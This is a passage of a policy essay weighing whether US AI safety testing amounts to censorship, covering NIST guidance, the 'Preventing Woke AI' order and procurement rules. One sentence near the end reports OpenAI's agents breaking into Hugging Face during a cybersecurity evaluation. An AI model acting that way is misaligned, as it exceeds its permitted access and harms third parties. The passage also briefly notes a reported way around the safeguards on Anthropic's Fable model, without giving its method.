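Whether a safety test resembles moderating opinions depends on what the tester is looking for. Three federal documents address most of the disputed points. None is binding on companies, and they differ in how much they cover bias and truth.

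| Document | Dangerous capabilities | Bias and misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; control of physical systems; models that copy themselves | Bias and discrimination, but not misinformation |
| NIST guidance, July 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking | Harmful bias, hateful content, misinformation and disinformation |
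| AI Safety Institute's announcement of its testing agreements, August 2024 | "Capabilities and safety risks", with no list | Not mentioned |

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, welcomed the commitments mainly for the first kind of work. Its *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* singled out biological and cyber risks and self-replication. But the commitments themselves connect AI safety to content moderation, as Jordan does, because they also commit companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", the departments he holds responsible for removing lawful posts.

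To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a tester might give people without scientific training a planning task, let half use the model and half use a search engine, and ask biologists to grade the plans. NIST reported in July 2024 that research had found the models of the time added little to what a search engine provided. If a later model added a great deal, its developer could train it to refuse questions about making such weapons.

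An AI model's refusal to help with a dangerous biology request is content moderation, and a crude version of it would frustrate biology students, but it doesn't remove anyone's political opinion from the model. The biologists are grading whether a plan would work, and conservative and progressive biologists should give it much the same grade.

The tester might also ask the model whether the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. NIST's guidance suggests filters to stop a model from generating "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Before a filter can block false answers to this question, someone has to decide which answers are false. Facebook made that decision in February 2021, when it chose to remove posts about a laboratory leak. A chatbot that followed the same rule would have steered its users away from a question scientists had not settled. In a case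 like this, testing a model for misinformation is the same as moderating opinions, and Jordan's objection is sound.

The guidance also draws directly on the administration's earlier work on misinformation. NIST took its definition of "information integrity" from a 2022 White House plan for research on that subject. This is better evidence of continuity than a timeline, because it shows that the later policy reused a term from the earlier one.

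The staff report nonetheless makes the guidance look more concerned with opinions than it is. It quotes only parts of two recommendations. One is mainly about tracing where content came from and checking digital signatures, and mentions detecting "patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation" at the end. The other recommends checking a model's output for potential misinformation, but also for weapons information and for sexual images made without consent. Much of the guidance under "information integrity" concerns the origin of content, and a label identifying a video as AI-generated does not address the video's argument.

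Bias is harder to classify, because NIST uses the word for several things. A system that recognises white faces more accurately than black ones makes measurable errors, and police who rely on it may arrest the wrong person. NIST's guidance also covers "denigrating" content, and whether a chatbot's joke is denigrating is closer to a matter of opinion.

Some Republicans in Congress accept that AI can discriminate. A House task force on AI, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published a 253-page report on 17 December 2024, the day before Jordan's staff published theirs, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The task force recognised that discrimination can result from an AI system's design, its training data or its users' mistakes. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, praised the report's attention to police use of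 facial recognition. The hands-off rule that Jordan's staff recommended would cover facial recognition errors as well as jokes.

Jordan's concern about leverage applies even to a purely technical test. Someone testing a model for biological-weapons risks might mention in a meeting that its answers on elections were causing concern. Even without a threat, the company would understand that an agreeable reply might help its launch go smoothly.

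The seriousness of that risk depends on the tester's power, and in 2024 the testers had little. The AI Safety Institute planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic under its agreements with them, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which mentions no power to block or delay a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. Either company could apparently have released its model without following the advice, although it might have hesitated to offend an administration that was planning new rules.

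A legal requirement to pass a test before release would give officials much more leverage. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the tests to a written list of dangerous capabilities and requiring testers to record every change they ask for. A request about elections would then clearly violate the limits, and investigators could find it later. These rules would address most of Jordan's concern while keeping the biological tests.

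### Does Jordan apply one standard?

On 23 September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet answered Jordan's subpoenas with a letter about YouTube and Google's other services. They wrote that senior Biden officials had conducted "repeated and sustained outreach" and pressed the company over COVID-19 posts that broke none of its rules. They called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content. The Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025) reports that the company also planned to let creators banned under YouTube's old rules on political speech return.

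Google's lawyers wrote in their letter that the company "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently" while officials pressed it, a passage that appears in Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025). Lawfare, a legal publication, also noted that Google described itself as having resisted. The Washington Times (2025), however, reported that Google said it had been "forced into removing content". The letter is good evidence that officials pressed Google but poor evidence that the pressure worked. The internal company documents behind the May 2024 report from Jordan's committee are better evidence on that point.

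Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article and is openly contemptuous of Jordan, argues that Google's letter exposes a double standard. He says Jordan's subpoenas and demands are themselves an attempt by a government official to dictate moderation, because Jordan wants YouTube to leave up content he favours. In the same letter, Google objected to government interference and gave Jordan changes he wanted.

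Jordan made this charge easier to bring by announcing that YouTube would take back the creators "due to our oversight efforts", as The Blaze reported. Google had reason to want good relations with a powerful chairman whose party controlled Congress and the White House, and Jordan counts it as coercion when a company gives in for that kind of reason. He can take credit for the change only if his oversight caused it, and in that case the oversight meets his own definition of coercion.

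There is a serious defence of what Jordan did. To write sensible laws about government pressure, Congress needs to know what officials and companies said to each other, and companies rarely volunteer those records. A subpoena for documents doesn't order anyone to restore an account. Jordan couldn't fine Google or bring an antitrust case against it, but the president's appointees could. The outcome was also different, since people regained a chance to speak on YouTube and nobody lost one.

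The defence applies better to the demand for documents than to the campaign around it. Jordan and other Republicans had pressed technology companies to reverse moderation policies from the Biden years, according to Value the Markets' *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for COVID-19 and election misinformation*. Pressure to restore posts can also raise a First Amendment problem, because a private platform has its own right to decide what it will carry. Darrell Issa, a California Republican on Jordan's subcommittee, argued at the February 2024 hearing that the ban on abridging speech binds all three branches of government. By that reasoning, Jordan's seat in Congress doesn't exempt him. But nobody has produced a message from him threatening Google with a specific punishment unless it restores an account, so the case against him is also weak under the test in *Vullo*.

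Committee Democrats have mostly accused Republicans of selective outrage. At the 2024 hearing, Stacey Plaskett complained that it was the subcommittee's sixth on the topic, which she dismissed as "conspiracy theories". She and her colleagues spent much of their time on Trump's threats to use the government against his opponents. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Jamie Raskin used a 2025 hearing to put news articles about Republican requests to remove content into the record. One reported that Twitter kept a database of Republican requests, and another that the Trump administration had told Facebook to take down posts about toppling statues.

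Raskin's articles undermine any suggestion that only Democrats engage in jawboning. They strengthen the case for a rule that would bind both parties, though they don't show that the Biden White House behaved properly. Lukianoff had already asked for such a rule in 2024, predicting that Democrats would "immediately get this" once a Republican administration tried the same thing. He told the members that anyone who feared how the next president might use such power should oppose jawboning now.

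## How far Republican AI policy shares the argument

Other Republicans make Jordan's argument, and at least two of them cite his subcommittee's reports. The Trump administration uses similar language without citing him, and some of its policies give officials more influence over AI companies than officials had under Biden.

### Cruz and Hageman

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which is chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, investigated the cybersecurity agency CISA. In *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, published in autumn 2025, they concluded that CISA had pressed platforms to act against lawful posts without authority from Congress. They also warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI.

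Cruz's staff cited both of Jordan's subcommittee reports and quoted the one on NSF grants. But Cruz had publicly demanded answers about federal money for misinformation research in October 2023, four months before Jordan's staff published their first report on the subject. His staff had counted more than a hundred grants for such research, worth over $66 million.

Their most useful addition is about the term "red-teaming". In computer security, it traditionally means attacking a system as a hacker would, to find its weak points. Biden's executive order extended it to finding "harmful or discriminatory outputs" from an AI model. A company that accepted red-teaming as a security measure could therefore end up searching for offensive answers too. The order's definition covered both tasks, so it explains better than Jordan's timeline how safety work might spread to opinions.

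The rest of the Senate staff's case on AI has less support. They wrote that the Biden administration "required" companies that had made the voluntary commitments to undergo testing in ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing AI risks. Yet one source they cite is NIST's announcement of agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that were not legally binding. They also alleged that the Department of Homeland Security planned to censor AI. The memos they quote set up a group of lawyers to advise on the department's use of new technology, and mention threats from the misuse of AI. The staff wrote only that an AI censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time".

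To their credit, they printed replies from technology companies that weaken the claim that CISA controlled what platforms removed. Google wrote in April 2024 that it judged flagged posts "without regard for the source", and Yahoo and Reddit denied that CISA had contacted them about content on their sites. Google later complained to Jordan about senior Biden officials, so its two accounts can both be true.

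Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee wants federal agencies to disclose their contacts with companies on matters that may affect speech, and platforms to have a way to report jawboning. It also wants Congress, before considering any new AI regulation, to stop existing programmes from restricting speech in the name of preventing harm. Those programmes include the renamed AI Safety Institute, even though Trump appointees now run it. Cruz's staff would let officials keep contacting companies under clearer limits, whereas Jordan's staff wanted officials to stay out of companies' decisions on bias and misinformation.

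Jordan influenced Harriet Hageman more directly, since she sat on his subcommittee. In July 2026, she cited both of the subcommittee's reports in support of her Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let people sue officials who use AI to violate their speech rights. As she describes it, the bill fits the NSF grants better than private pressure on AI developers, the main concern of the December 2024 report, because an official who asks a company to change its model's answers isn't obviously using AI to censor anyone. Plaintiffs would also need standing, which the social-media plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked, and a chatbot user would struggle to show that a particular official had caused a particular answer.

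### Jordan's recommendations under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, a month after Jordan's staff published "Censorship's Next Frontier". This ended the order's requirement that developers report their safety-test results, which was the compulsory part of the policy that Jordan's staff had criticised. Republicans had already promised repeal in their July 2024 platform, where they complained that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and called for development "rooted in Free Speech". The timing is therefore weak evidence that Jordan's staff persuaded Trump.

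Jordan's staff had recommended that the government stay out of companies' decisions about algorithms and training data when those decisions concern misinformation or bias. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly followed this advice. It called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its risk-management framework. The framework is voluntary, so this change would only remove advice. The plan also told agencies to contract only with developers who kept their models free from "top-down ideological bias". To apply that rule, officials have to examine how a developer handles bias.

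The administration had already narrowed the government's testing work. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", a claim very close to Jordan's. But Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He separated tests of dangerous capabilities from work on bias and misinformation, a distinction Jordan's staff had largely ignored. The separation was incomplete because the Action Plan also had the center check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which is a test of opinions.

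The administration did almost exactly what Jordan's staff wanted on research funding. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled grants and announced that it would stop supporting research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. Jordan and Cruz had both campaigned against this research, so their influence is hard to separate. The NSF cited Trump's January order against federal censorship.

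His staff also wanted the government to stop working with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship. Vice President JD Vance took a similar position at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for policing "so-called misinformation" and promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also suggested that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, the kind of regulatory capture Lukianoff worried about. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. But it still works with foreign governments on AI security, and in September 2025 it agreed with Britain to have their AI testing bodies cooperate.

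The broadest recommendation was that Congress avoid needless AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to draft proposals for a national AI law that would override some state laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Overriding state laws would deprive state officials of the kind of leverage that Jordan's staff feared federal officials would have. But when he gave that order, Trump had already given the federal government a new source of leverage through its contracts.

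### The "Preventing Woke AI" order

Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025, the day he released the Action Plan. It allows agencies to buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

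The order's first example of a bad model is one that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. This is plainly Gemini, although the order does not name Google. Jordan had used the same episode, but it was so widely known that Trump's advisers did not need him to point it out. Neither the order nor the guidance on carrying it out cites his committee.

The best defence of the order is that the government is acting as a customer. Any customer can insist on a product that gives accurate answers, and the order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. It also lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions or other documents that reveal its ideological judgments. The Supreme Court gives the government wide freedom to choose what it pays for. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance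 for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, an agency has more freedom to specify the chatbot it buys than to demand changes to the version everyone else uses.

Trump went beyond procurement at the signing and urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The appeal contained no threat and would probably be lawful under *Vullo*, but it might still count as coercion under Jordan's broader definition, since many of the companies Trump was addressing wanted federal contracts.

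The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the principles into purchasing rules that December. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask vendors for their usage policies, technical summaries and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask what a model's safety filters block, how the model scored on tests of political bias, and whether the developer changed it to satisfy a foreign government. That last question resembles Jordan's inquiry into European rules.

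The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias, but the OMB memo lets each agency decide whether it needs the test results. The memo exempts national-security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. But OMB tells agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

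The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed much tougher terms in March 2026. Under its proposal, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a model "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of its developer's own policies. The law firm Baker Botts warned that this would apply to companies' trust-and-safety filters and limits on use. Jordan's staff had objected to officials encouraging refusals, and GSA proposed to forbid them. That ban would also let the government override a company's moderation decisions, though only for the government's own use.

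GSA dropped that term in June after contractors objected, but made the neutrality rule stricter. The March draft had required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The new version requires them to "ensure" compliance, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The government could test a model at any time without warning, and would have to reveal its test questions only if it punished the contractor for bias. A contractor that lost its contract for bias might have to pay for removing the model, up to an agreed limit. The clause was still a proposal when PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, filed comments on 3 August.

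These terms create the problem that Jordan's staff described under Biden. "Ideological dogma" is as vague as "harmful bias", and a contractor that cannot see the test has to guess what will pass. GSA's June draft no longer names DEI as an example, which makes the rule more even-handed but less clear about what it covers. Biden's voluntary commitments were not tied to contract payments, so Trump's procurement rules are more coercive under Jordan's own definition of coercion.

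They are also narrower, because they apply to what the government buys. A company could sell agencies a specially configured model and leave its public chatbot alone. If it used one model for everybody to save money, a rule about federal purchasing would shape what ordinary users read. Critics of the order would then need to show that an answer given to the public changed because of something officials did, which is the evidence Jordan lacks about Biden.

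Trump's order mostly redirects government influence over AI models rather than removing it. Both he and Biden wanted companies to reduce bias in their models, but they disagreed about which bias mattered. Biden warned in his AI order that AI had intensified inequality and caused new forms of discrimination, while Trump treats efforts to correct those harms as the danger. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the two views the inverse of each other.

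### The 2026 framework and Jordan's response

On 20 March 2026, the administration published its proposals for a national AI law. The proposals do not bind Congress. One of the seven sections is titled "Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech", according to the Texas Bankers Association's *White House provides AI policy framework* (2026). Others cover children, workers, copyright and state laws. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the administration also warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. This warning fits Jordan's complaint about terms such as "harmful bias".

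Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) reports that the plan's censorship section responds to conservatives' allegations that technology companies are biased against them, which the companies deny. Jordan's constitutional argument is about officials who pressure companies, so a law against such pressure would address it. But a law that punished companies for their own bias would give officials a say in how a private company's model treats political opinions, which is what he objects to.

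Jordan welcomed the framework the same day in a joint statement with Speaker Mike Johnson and three other House Republican leaders. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026) records their promise to pursue legislation that would give companies certainty, protect consumers and make children's online safety a priority. They also wanted to "beat China in the global AI race". They did not mention censorship, although the framework has a section on it. The omission is weak evidence that Jordan had lost interest, because a joint statement tends to include what all five leaders want to stress. That month he was also pressing ten companies for records of their dealings with European regulators.

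### Republicans who see other dangers

Many Republicans discuss AI risk without treating it as a pretext for controlling speech. Jay Obernolte, who led the House task force on AI, used its December 2024 report to endorse guardrails to protect Americans and national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). That report and the one from Jordan's staff gave House Republicans two quite different accounts of AI policy before Trump took office.

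Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has gone much further in the Senate. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring federal testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. Jordan's staff feared this kind of power. Hawley also sponsored bills to keep AI companions away from children and to make large employers report jobs lost to AI. Banning AI companions for children restricts what they can hear from a model, so even that policy can raise First Amendment questions.

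In June 2026, the Trump administration used a stronger power than anything Jordan's staff had described under Biden. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two new Anthropic models, and effectively forced them offline, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Mythos is unusually good at finding security holes in code, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards. Amazon had told officials that its researchers might have found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, and its technical experts met government officials the following week.

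Obernolte and another Republican, Scott Franklin, joined two Democrats in asking what risk the department had seen and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. The department had given no official explanation. It had a plausible security reason, and nothing in Duncan's account suggests that officials objected to the models' opinions. But Anthropic had recently clashed with the Pentagon over its limits on using AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When officials can take a company's product offline without giving a public reason, outsiders cannot easily tell a security decision from punishment. This supports Jordan's point about leverage, although here a Republican administration had the leverage.

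A bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would introduce audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Jordan's view of the bill would depend largely on whether auditors examined only dangerous capabilities or also "harmful" answers. Examining answers could revive the dispute over NIST's guidance.

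The risk of AI hacking became harder to dismiss that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that by September the heads of several AI companies appeared to agree on the need for regulation, but Congress had reached no consensus. Speaker Johnson favoured a "partnership" with the companies. Cruz's Commerce Committee, whose staff had warned a year earlier that AI rules could become a tool of censorship, was holding bipartisan talks on legislation. OpenAI supported the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared companies would end up policing themselves.

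Other Republicans dismissed the industry's warnings as an attempt to make money and deeply distrusted the largest AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). The outlet is hostile to Republicans, so its account may exaggerate their indifference to the warnings. These Republicans accuse companies of exaggerating danger for profit, whereas Jordan accuses officials of using safety to control speech. A Republican could believe both, but limiting officials' contact with AI companies would not stop a company from exaggerating.

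Jordan does not appear to have commented publicly on the Anthropic restrictions, the FRONTIER Act or the hacking incidents, though he may have done so in interviews that received little coverage.
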